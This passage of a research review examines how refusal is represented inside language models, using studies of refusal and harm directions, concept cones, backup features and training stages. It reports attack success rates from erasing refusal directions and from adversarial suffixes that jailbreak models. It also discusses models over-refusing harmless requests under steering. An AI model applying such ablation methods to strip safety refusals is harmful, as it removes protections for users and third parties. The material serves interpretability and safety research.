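Another sparse autoencoder study, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), examined a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. Most of its component features concerned style, such as hedging, politeness, official-sounding language and apology. Only one feature produced the opening token that carried the direction's causal effect. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that a refusal direction can be shallow, although a direction found by comparing refusals with wrong answers is less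 likely to encode harm.

Harm doesn't seem to be one direction, though the directions for different categories of harm can share much of their structure. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi computed directions for seven categories in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The directions were related but never merged during training. Those for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime were fairly close together, while the one for privacy violations was furthest from the others. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 55 narrower categories and found that the resulting directions occupied a space with very few dimensions.

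Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more from one category to another than refusal directions did. A model could therefore represent harm in several ways that all contribute to a more general refusal signal.

Steering experiments also suggest that harm is only one input to refusal. The unmodified OLMo model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless requests. Adding harm directions made it refuse far more, sometimes nearly every request, but subtracting them lowered the refusal rate only modestly. Pace and colleagues infer that harm does not fully explain refusal. They steered at a single layer, so later layers may also have recomputed some of the harm signal.

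### What refusal depends on in four model families

A model's refusals might depend on its moral judgment, meaning its approval or disapproval of something. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing refusal with moral judgment. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B and pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly.

The experiment uses patching, a method Arditi and Obeso used on Llama 2, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Copying activations from the run on a harmless request into the run on a harmful one lowers the refusal signal, and the size of the drop is the full effect. The next step is to copy only the part of the activations that lies along certain directions. If this produces a quarter of the full effect, those directions account for about a quarter of what changes refusal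 between the two requests.

In the first 23 pairs, copying everything changed the refusal signal by −0.083. Copying only the harm direction changed it by −0.026, while copying three random directions changed it by less than 0.001. The effect was therefore specific to the harm direction, and it was about a third as large as the effect of copying everything.

Reblitz-Richardson next used 42 pairs, the original ones plus 19 new ones, to copy a growing number of directions that distinguish moral content from neutral text. The table gives the share of the full effect that each copy reproduced.

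| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Refusal levelled off slightly below 0.33, the value the harm direction produced alone, while moral judgment continued to rise. OLMo evidently contains moral information that affects its judgments but has little effect on whether it refuses.

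The sample is too small to establish this contrast. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. Refusal plateaued in both the original and the new pairs, though less clearly in the new ones. The figures for moral judgment come from pairs common to both runs, so they were not retested on the new pairs.

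Harm is at most part of the explanation for refusal in OLMo, although Reblitz-Richardson describes the harm signal as what refusal "reads". The harm direction reproduced only a third of the effect on refusal, and about three-quarters of the effect lay outside all 16 moral directions, so most of what changed the refusal signal between paired requests remains unidentified.

The other three models gave different results, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

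| Model | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Patching, 42 pairs | Refusal levels off at 0.24, near the level for harm alone (0.33); judgment reaches 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching at an earlier layer | Refusal reaches 0.85 and judgment 0.79; harm alone gives 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Patching, 19 pairs | Refusal reaches 0.54; harm alone gives 0.38; the comparison with judgment is unresolved |
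| GPT-OSS-20B | Cosine similarity only | During reasoning, the refusal direction scores 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content |

In Llama, refusal depended on moral content about as much as moral judgment did. When Reblitz-Richardson removed Llama's refusal direction, the model's accuracy on 48 moral questions fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on moral judgment in OLMo or Qwen. This suggests that Llama's refusal direction does more than trigger refusal words, and that Zhao and colleagues' description may not fit every model equally well.

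The difference between Llama and OLMo also depends on which layer is measured. At the layer used for Llama, OLMo's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the researcher could choose among suitable layers.

For GPT-OSS, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the request. A high score was almost inevitable because the directions came from overlapping sets of requests. The lower similarity measured in the model's reasoning is therefore more informative. Arguments placed in GPT-OSS's reasoning could also change whether it refused. An argument that a harmless request was harmful led to refusal in all 7 cases, and arguments that harmful requests were acceptable turned 6 of 10 refusals into answers.

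### Whether a cluster is a belief

Zhao and colleagues say that a model can answer a request while believing it to be harmful. They use "belief" to mean only that the activation is closer to one cluster than to the other. The word implies that the model has assessed what the request could lead to, but the clusters might instead reflect how harmful requests tend to be worded. The same uncertainty applies to detectors such as Latent Guard, which they built on the harmfulness signal.

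In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading such a signal can be. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on model activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. High accuracy on these prompts therefore didn't require understanding harm.

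In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one dataset, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 21% of the resulting harmless requests as harmless. When they reworded those requests without changing the meaning, the figure rose to 96%. Alarming words also caused the probes to flag 40–80% of the safe questions from XSTest, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

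Some probes also identified almost none of the harmful requests in unfamiliar datasets. They may still have scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, but with a threshold that was wrong for the new data.

Alarming words are a less likely explanation for Zhao and colleagues' clusters. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain such words, yet their representations at the end of the request were closer to the harmless cluster. Sentence structure is harder to rule out, because a harmful request that the model answers may be phrased much like one it refuses. Reply inversion is better evidence than clustering here, because a direction that encoded only phrasing should not systematically change answers about harm. However, the control failed on Llama 3.1, which limits how far this argument extends.

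Pace and colleagues checked for the same problem by following OLMo's harm directions through training. They measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ordinary test prompts, this rate was very high even near the start of training, before OLMo could have learned what harm was. When a language model rewrote the prompts in different vocabulary, some of the early rates fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

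The clearest test used Wang and colleagues' prompts, which match in structure but differ in content. The untrained OLMo model scored near chance on them, and its score generally rose during training, so OLMo does learn to distinguish harmful from harmless content in similar sentences. A high score on an ordinary test set can't establish this, because differences in wording alone can produce one.

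## Whether refusal uses one direction or several

Even if the refusal direction encodes the decision to refuse rather than the harmfulness of a request, a model might reach that decision in several ways. Researchers disagree about this partly because three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that one direction is enough to control refusal, so erasing it makes the model answer and adding it makes the model decline. A stronger claim is that only one such direction exists. The strongest is that the model computes refusal in one dimension, reducing every reason to decline to a single number. The 2024 experiments that controlled refusal with one direction leave open whether other directions exist and how a model computes refusal.

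### The case for one direction

A chat model may detect requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm in different ways, but it must then either answer or decline, usually by the first word of its response. It is therefore plausible that refusals on all these subjects depend on one shared signal. If they do, erasing that signal should stop all of them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that erasing one vector stopped most refusals in 13 models, and that adding it made the models decline harmless requests on unrelated subjects.

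Different methods also lead to similar directions. The blog post *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace* reports that difference-in-means and trained classifiers give directions that are closely but not perfectly aligned. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B and found that one dominant direction governed refusal.

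However, one direction is not always enough. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) compared erasing one direction from eight models with erasing two to seven closely related directions. The table gives attack success rates on 159 harmful requests.

| Model | One direction erased | Several directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 88% |
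| Qwen 7B | 81% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5% | 26% |

Removing one direction stopped most refusals in the smaller Qwen models but left most in place in Llama and Gemma. Each model ran with its default system prompt, which had also preserved many of Llama 2's refusals in the 2024 experiments. The comparison somewhat favours the larger sets of directions, because Piras and colleagues chose them by testing many combinations for attack success. The directions in a set were also closely related, so together they may capture one signal that a single average estimates badly. The result weakens the claim that one difference-in-means vector suffices in every model, but it is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

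### Finding directions by gradient descent

Difference-in-means yields one direction for each layer and token position, so it is a poor way to find out how many other directions would work. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them directly in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They required a refusal direction to meet two conditions. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and subtracting more must make it steadily less likely. Erasing the direction must make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, without changing how it handles harmless ones.

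They then turned these requirements into an error score and used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to find a vector that lowers it. The search starts from a random vector and measures how far the model is from three targets: refusing harmless requests when the vector is added, answering harmful ones when it is erased, and keeping its usual predictions on harmless requests when it is erased. It then calculates what small change to each entry of the vector would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed.

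The main practical difference between the gradient search and the older difference-in-means method is that the search has a target for harmless requests. This lets it balance side effects against control over refusal while it optimizes the direction. With difference-in-means, a researcher can discard a direction that has large side effects but can't adjust it.

The gradient-found directions removed refusal about as well as difference-in-means did. On JailbreakBench, the attack success rates from erasing the two kinds of direction were within 2.3 percentage points of each other in all seven models. The side effects on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which all 13 of the 2024 models lost points, were smaller:

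| Model | Unmodified | Difference-in-means direction erased | Gradient-found direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, truthfulness scores fell 40% less with the gradient-found direction than with the difference-in-means direction, so some of the damage must come from other things the difference-in-means direction captures besides refusal. But scores still fell in every model. Disputing false claims and refusing requests may share some mechanisms, or the search may not have fully separated them.

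These results also count against the claim that only one refusal direction exists, since a second vector with measurably different side effects passed the same tests. It is uncertain how different the underlying mechanism is. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the example answers for training by erasing or adding the difference-in-means direction, so the search learned to reproduce the effects of the direction it was meant to improve on. They list as a limitation that directions trained on the same answers may not capture fully distinct mechanisms.

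### Concept cones

The researchers next looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. On a map, north and east are perpendicular, and every direction between them is a mixture of some north and some east. If north, east and everything between them all control refusal, that quarter of the map is a two-dimensional concept cone. In general, a cone consists of all the mixtures

**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ

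where the vectors **b** are perpendicular to one another, no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. The λs cannot be negative because a mixture containing "minus north" could weaken refusal where north strengthens it.

To find a cone, the search adjusts all the perpendicular vectors together, scoring the vectors themselves and random mixtures of them. Wollschläger and colleagues then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and erased them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though quality fell as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the least effective directions became much weaker at five dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model), leaving room for more perpendicular directions.

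A model could have a cone of infinitely many refusal directions even if its later layers measured refusal along only one line. Suppose they measure it only along north-east, and a harmful request produces an activation one step north and one step east. Erasing either the north or the east component halves the activation's extent along north-east. If the model needs more than half of the usual signal to refuse, either erasure stops it from refusing.

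This explanation is less convincing for cones with more dimensions. If five perpendicular directions contribute equally, erasing one removes only a fifth of the signal at that point, so the explanation requires refusal to collapse after a small loss. The weakest directions do become less effective, roughly as the explanation predicts, but they still work in some models, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

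The researchers also checked whether different directions in a cone work on different requests. For each harmful request, they tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the one that worked best. For comparison, they erased one fixed direction and generated the same number of answers with random variation in word choice. Varying the direction succeeded more often when there were few attempts, which suggests that the directions complement one another. This advantage disappeared with many attempts, when random variation mattered more.

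### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If two directions **r** and **v** are perpendicular, erasing **v** does not immediately change the projection on **r**:

**r**·(**a** − (**a**·**v**)**v**) = **r**·**a** − (**a**·**v**)(**r**·**v**) = **r**·**a**

The last step holds because **r**·**v** is zero. But the equation covers only one activation at one point in the computation. The next layer processes the altered activation nonlinearly, so it may write less of **r** than it otherwise would.

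Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that is perpendicular to the difference-in-means one. Erasing either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions can be parts of the same mechanism. The researchers proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if erasing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

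With this condition added, the search still found several refusal directions in turn, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found earlier. Later ones were less effective, but they removed refusals far more often than random vectors did. When the researchers erased these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each one, and with four it was higher than when they erased the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

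That is the best evidence that refusal in this model has more than one part, because copies of a single signal should not produce steadily increasing effects. It is weaker evidence that the model has several complete refusal mechanisms, because two signals can leave each other unchanged and still feed the same later component. *Refusal is complicated as hell*, a blog post about two perpendicular directions linked to different categories of harm, similarly cautions that geometrically distinct components may not have distinct causes.

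Gradient descent could also find a vector that disrupts refusal when researchers erase it but plays no part in the model's normal processing. To address this, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to elicit a compliant answer while reducing the presence of one independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced its presence and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Input text can therefore change how strongly this direction is present, but the test does not establish that the change caused the compliance, because the training rewarded both.

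### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two concern requests beyond the model's abilities, including "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person with a body and a past. Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one comes from XSTest, the test set for over-refusal. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind.

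In Gemma, cosine similarities between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crime had a similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Recomputing a direction from different prompts of the same kind gave an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

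A cosine similarity of 0.5 is far above chance for random vectors, but the method could produce it without a shared refusal signal. Each direction is a refusal average minus a harmless average, and nearly all of them use the same pool of harmless requests. If the harmless average and two refusal averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The clustering of safety directions is informative, but the typical similarity is weak evidence for or against a shared signal.

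In the appendices, Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from harmless requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Its similarity to the usual direction, which is computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, was only about 0.10. The similarity should have been much higher if both directions captured a general decision to refuse. However, the estimates for refused harmless requests were less stable, and one version based on XSTest gave a similarity of 0.39.

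### One control with several styles

Adding the directions had similar effects despite their different geometry. The test set had 100 requests the model should decline and 100 harmless ones. The table shows results for four directions in Gemma, with refusals of the first group before the slash and refusals of harmless requests after it.

| Direction added | Weakest steering | Second level | Third level | Strongest steering |
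|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Humanizing requests | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

As steering grew stronger, Gemma refused nearly every request, including harmless ones. Safety directions had this effect at lower strengths, but the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was similar across directions. Six of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 65% to 71% of harmless requests at some strength, and at those strengths it refused 95% to 100% of the requests it should decline. The latter rates are so close to the maximum that small differences between directions would be hard to detect.

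Llama and Qwen mostly followed the same pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates near 50% even at the steering strength reported as its main result. The rates without steering are also unclear. Joad and colleagues balanced the test set so that both should be 50%, yet they list 44% and 26% for unsteered Llama. It is therefore uncertain whether Gemma's over-refusal of 20% to 29% under weak steering was an improvement.

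The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it was "not a person" if steered with the humanizing direction, and said it didn't understand if steered with the direction for incomplete requests. A language model sorted 25 steered answers per direction by the reason they gave. In Gemma, the humanizing direction always led to refusals based on the model's abilities, and the general safety direction always led to refusals based on harm. The match between direction and reason was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the humanizing direction, at 48%.

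Subject matter does not fully explain these styles. Prompts about politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and prompts about technology and about health each appeared in ten. In another test, the researchers rewrote the prompts behind a direction so that they kept their subject but invited a different kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised ability-based refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites moved the answers by only four to seven out of 50, and two had no measurable effect.

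### Erasing one kind of refusal

If all refusals depended on the same direction, erasing the direction found for one kind of refusal should also remove the other kinds. Joad and colleagues tested this on harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests that each model normally refused. The table gives the share of refusals that each erasure removed.

| Direction erased | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
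|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Humanizing requests | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Pooled from all 11 kinds, as given in the main results | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Pooled evenly from all 11 kinds, average of five samples in the appendix | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Second safety direction, from other prompts in the same dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

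The paper concludes that directions for one kind of refusal transfer poorly to others and that a pooled direction transfers broadly, which would indicate a shared core. The appendix supports a weaker version of this conclusion, because its averages for evenly pooled directions are much lower than the main results, and in Qwen the five samples ranged from 17% to 64%. The higher figures in the main results match other entries in the appendix. Qwen's 87.1% comes from the second safety direction, which did not use the pool, and the other two figures come from the best samples of a different pooling method that also filtered the prompts.

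The results for safety conflict too. According to the paper's text, erasing a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals and leaves 30% to 50% of most other kinds of refusal. A separate appendix test supports this, especially for Gemma, whose refusals determined the test set. After the erasure, Gemma refused 0% to 15% of the safety, policy and advice requests and 34% to 45% of the others. But in the table, erasing the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals overall and 2.5% of its refusals of content-policy requests.

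These cannot be equally good measurements of one direction. The test behind the text probably used something close to the second safety direction, which in Gemma removed 96% of refusals about content policy but only 25% of the others. If so, the weak general safety direction was a poor estimate, since it failed on the refusals it was derived from. The directions for other kinds of refusal may also be poor estimates, because the researchers used a single layer and token position in each model to compute all the directions they erased, without choosing the best candidate for each kind.

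The evidence is stronger that removing a single direction affects safety refusals more than other refusals. Even the best pooled direction in Gemma removed 97% of content-policy refusals but only 41% of those about missing information or abilities. *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, a small informal study, found a similar difference. After its researchers erased a direction computed from safety prompts, the model accepted harmful prompts from that category but still rejected ones from a policy category. One direction may be enough to remove most safety refusals without controlling everything a user would call a refusal.

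### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study why distinct directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they looked for features that activated more often on refused requests than on answered harmless ones. Steering with a small group of these features reproduced the joint rise in refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects. The contributions of the selected features closely matched each kind's original direction, with average similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97.

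The features divide into a shared core and a specialised tail. At each of three layers in Gemma, the researchers listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of 11 kinds of refusal. Between 878 and 893 features per layer appeared on all 11 lists. The rest appeared on fewer lists and often matched a narrow subject or style, such as legal disclaimers or requests to transcribe audio. On this account, every direction is a different mixture of the core, which makes the model refuse, and parts of the tail, which influence what it says when refusing.

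The account fits the steering results, but the counts may exaggerate the size of the core. A sparse autoencoder activates few of its features at each token, so a list of 1,000 features probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused from answered requests. These features could recur across lists for reasons unrelated to refusal. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4 assigned them from the prompts that activated each feature most, and it gave one feature two different labels, missing input when it used the combined data and malware and doxxing when it used prompts about crime.

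### Backup features

A model may also contain backup refusal features that stay inactive until the usual ones are disabled. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report such features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose suppression made the models answer harmful requests, and found 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Many of these features were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter.

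To see whether the inactive features could be ignored, the researchers suppressed only the active ones. Out of 861 harmful requests, Llama then answered 372, down from about 600 when the inactive features were suppressed too, and Gemma answered 103, down from about 280. Suppressing a feature that stays inactive should change nothing, so some must have become active once the others were suppressed. Researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. A feature that is inactive in a normal run may therefore still matter to refusal.

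In Llama, 74% of the backups became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and a chat model's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so features there can't be responding to what the user asked. They may reflect a general disturbance from the suppression, although they can still influence refusal because later tokens draw on the marker's activation. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features to high values, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful and then, at higher values, refused to discuss it, while Llama produced only stray uses of "no".

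### Whether the computation is nonlinear

Backups imply that the effect of suppressing one feature depends on the state of others. Prakash and colleagues looked for more such interactions with a factorization machine, a model that predicts an outcome from individual features and pairs of features. In Llama, the group of features they assembled with its help produced answers to 57% of harmful requests, compared with about 12% (101 of 861) for features chosen by a linear classifier. The researchers conclude that refusal features interact nonlinearly, but the comparison was uneven because they ranked only the factorization machine's features by similarity to ones already known to matter.

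Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear, based on the shape of the activations. They studied six models with at most 3.2 billion parameters and compressed activations on harmful and harmless requests into simple maps, using one linear method (principal component analysis) and two nonlinear ones (t-SNE and UMAP). They scored how well each map separated the two groups, from 0 for complete overlap to about −1 for very strong separation. The best scores for each model were −0.40 to −0.51 with principal component analysis, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. Some maps also split harmful requests into smaller clusters.

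Harmful and harmless prompts can separate better on a nonlinear map even if refusal is linear. Both t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together, which tends to produce compact clusters even when a straight boundary would separate the groups. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, which may be unrelated to harm, so its map could miss a linear direction that separates the groups well. In other studies, linear classifiers do separate such prompts almost perfectly. Hildebrandt and colleagues also compared harmful with harmless requests, not refused with answered ones, and did not change any activations to test what controlled the models' behaviour.

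The dominant direction that Pan and colleagues found offers a better way to explain how refusal can be simple to control but complex to compute. They also found smaller, perpendicular directions for features such as role-playing and hypothetical narrative, and measured how these strengthened or weakened the dominant one. A model organised this way would compute refusal from several inputs, but erasing the dominant direction could bypass them all. The evidence comes from the changes that one kind of safety fine-tuning made to one model, so refusal could be organised differently in other models or after other training.

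## How training creates the refusal direction

Evidence from base models is mixed on whether the refusal direction first appears during safety training. Some of these models, which have had pretraining but no chat or safety training, already refuse many harmful requests. But a model's refusal direction before safety training usually points a very different way from its direction afterwards. Safety training seems to add a new signal to a behaviour the model partly had, and that signal may be so narrow because refusals use repetitive wording.

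### Refusals in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models trained from them. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat models.

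One possible source of these refusals is ChatGPT, whose own refusals have spread across the web and into newer training data. The researchers therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release. LLaMA also refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly and briefly, without the moral explanations its chat version gave. Commenters on the post doubted that the other two models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were pure base models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma's pretraining data, and the data for Qwen's successor included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models.

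Kissane then tried Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, and it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming that it did not understand. A commenter suggested that models do this because they predict what an assistant would write, and assistants often refuse harmful instructions.

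### Whether the base model's direction survives

Kissane and colleagues next tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. Adding a refusal direction, computed from either the base model or its chat version, made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. They concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. In LLaMA 1, however, ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. Ablating Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals in Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

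Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from base model to chat model. They ablated directions on harmful requests and added them on harmless ones. The table shows their results for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished chat model.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
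|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 79% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Chat | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat | Chat | 1% | 100% |
| Chat | Fine-tuned | 36% | 98% |
| Chat | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model. In the fine-tuned model, adding the base direction caused refusals, but ablating it did not prevent them. The base direction also had very low cosine similarity with the directions from the other two models. By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three models and transferred well. Du and colleagues also report poor transfer from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues found good transfer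 from chat to base.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the angle more carefully in OLMo 3 7B, for which Ai2 has published copies saved during training. The refusal directions before and after safety training had a cosine similarity of 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions matched to the spread of the model's activations rarely exceeded 0.070, so the two refusal directions are related, but weakly. Estimates from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low similarity. Across 13 copies from late pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final form without drifting towards the chat model's, and the similarity between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

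OLMo's moral directions changed much less. Early in pretraining, their similarity to their end-of-pretraining form was already 0.869, and it rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages left them there. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.999 with the 0.155 for refusal, but the 0.999 covers only pretraining, while the 0.155 spans safety training. The gap is still large in the fairer comparison, 0.757 with 0.155.

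### How both results can hold

Kissane and colleagues describe training that strengthens an existing mechanism, while Reblitz-Richardson describes training that builds a new one. They studied different models, which may partly explain the difference, and they also used different measurements.

Refusals in a base model don't establish that chat training reuses the base model's refusal mechanism, because two models can both write "I cannot help with that" through different computations.

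If adding one model's refusal direction steers another model, the second model's later layers respond to that direction, but the two models' refusal directions need not be close. If their cosine similarity is 0.155, adding about 6.5 units of one moves an activation one unit along the other. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the steering strength, so a weak overlap could have been enough for the transfer to work.

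Transfer under ablation is harder to explain this way, because erasing one of two directions that are 81 degrees apart removes only about 2% of the other's squared length. The successful ablations in Qwen and Gemma are therefore the best evidence that those base models share some of the chat model's mechanism. The angle can't explain why transfer works better from chat to base than from base to chat, since it is the same both ways. Perhaps refusal is weaker in base models, so a smaller disturbance can stop it, but these studies did not test that.

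The cosine similarity between base and chat directions is hard to interpret. All three studies computed the base model's direction from harmful and harmless requests, but a base model answers many harmful requests, so this direction may mostly encode harm rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harm and refusal directions can be nearly perpendicular within a single chat model, so a low similarity might reflect that difference more than any effect of training. A better test would compare requests that the base model refused with requests that it answered.

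Safety training does seem to build something new, placing the refusal signal in a part of activation space that the model otherwise hardly uses. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo's activations normally vary less along the chat model's refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions. The base model's direction was not unusual in this respect.

### Which stage of training matters

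In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested the smaller OLMo 2 1B at its released training stages, using 60 harmful requests. The base model refused few of them, and ablation had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction. The direction changed little after that, but ablating it removed many more refusals after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), than after supervised fine-tuning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

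Du and colleagues' table shows the same pattern. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusals from 99% to 79% in the fine-tuned Llama and from 98% to 1% in the Llama chat model. Neither comparison establishes that preference training makes refusal depend more on one direction, because the two Llama models come from different developers and OLMo's training stages differ in data and length as well as method.

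More controlled work confirms that preference training can bring out differences between models that don't show after supervised fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differed in the final part of their pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, all six refused at about the same rate. After the same DPO training they diverged, and the version whose final pretraining data concerned safety refused harmful requests most consistently.

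The content of the preference data matters too. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a related bias towards harmless options in two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters. In the Instruct model, the bias first appeared at DPO. The Think model went through the same stages but never acquired it. Its preference data was ranked by the quality of reasoning, while the Instruct model's was ranked by how an assistant behaved.

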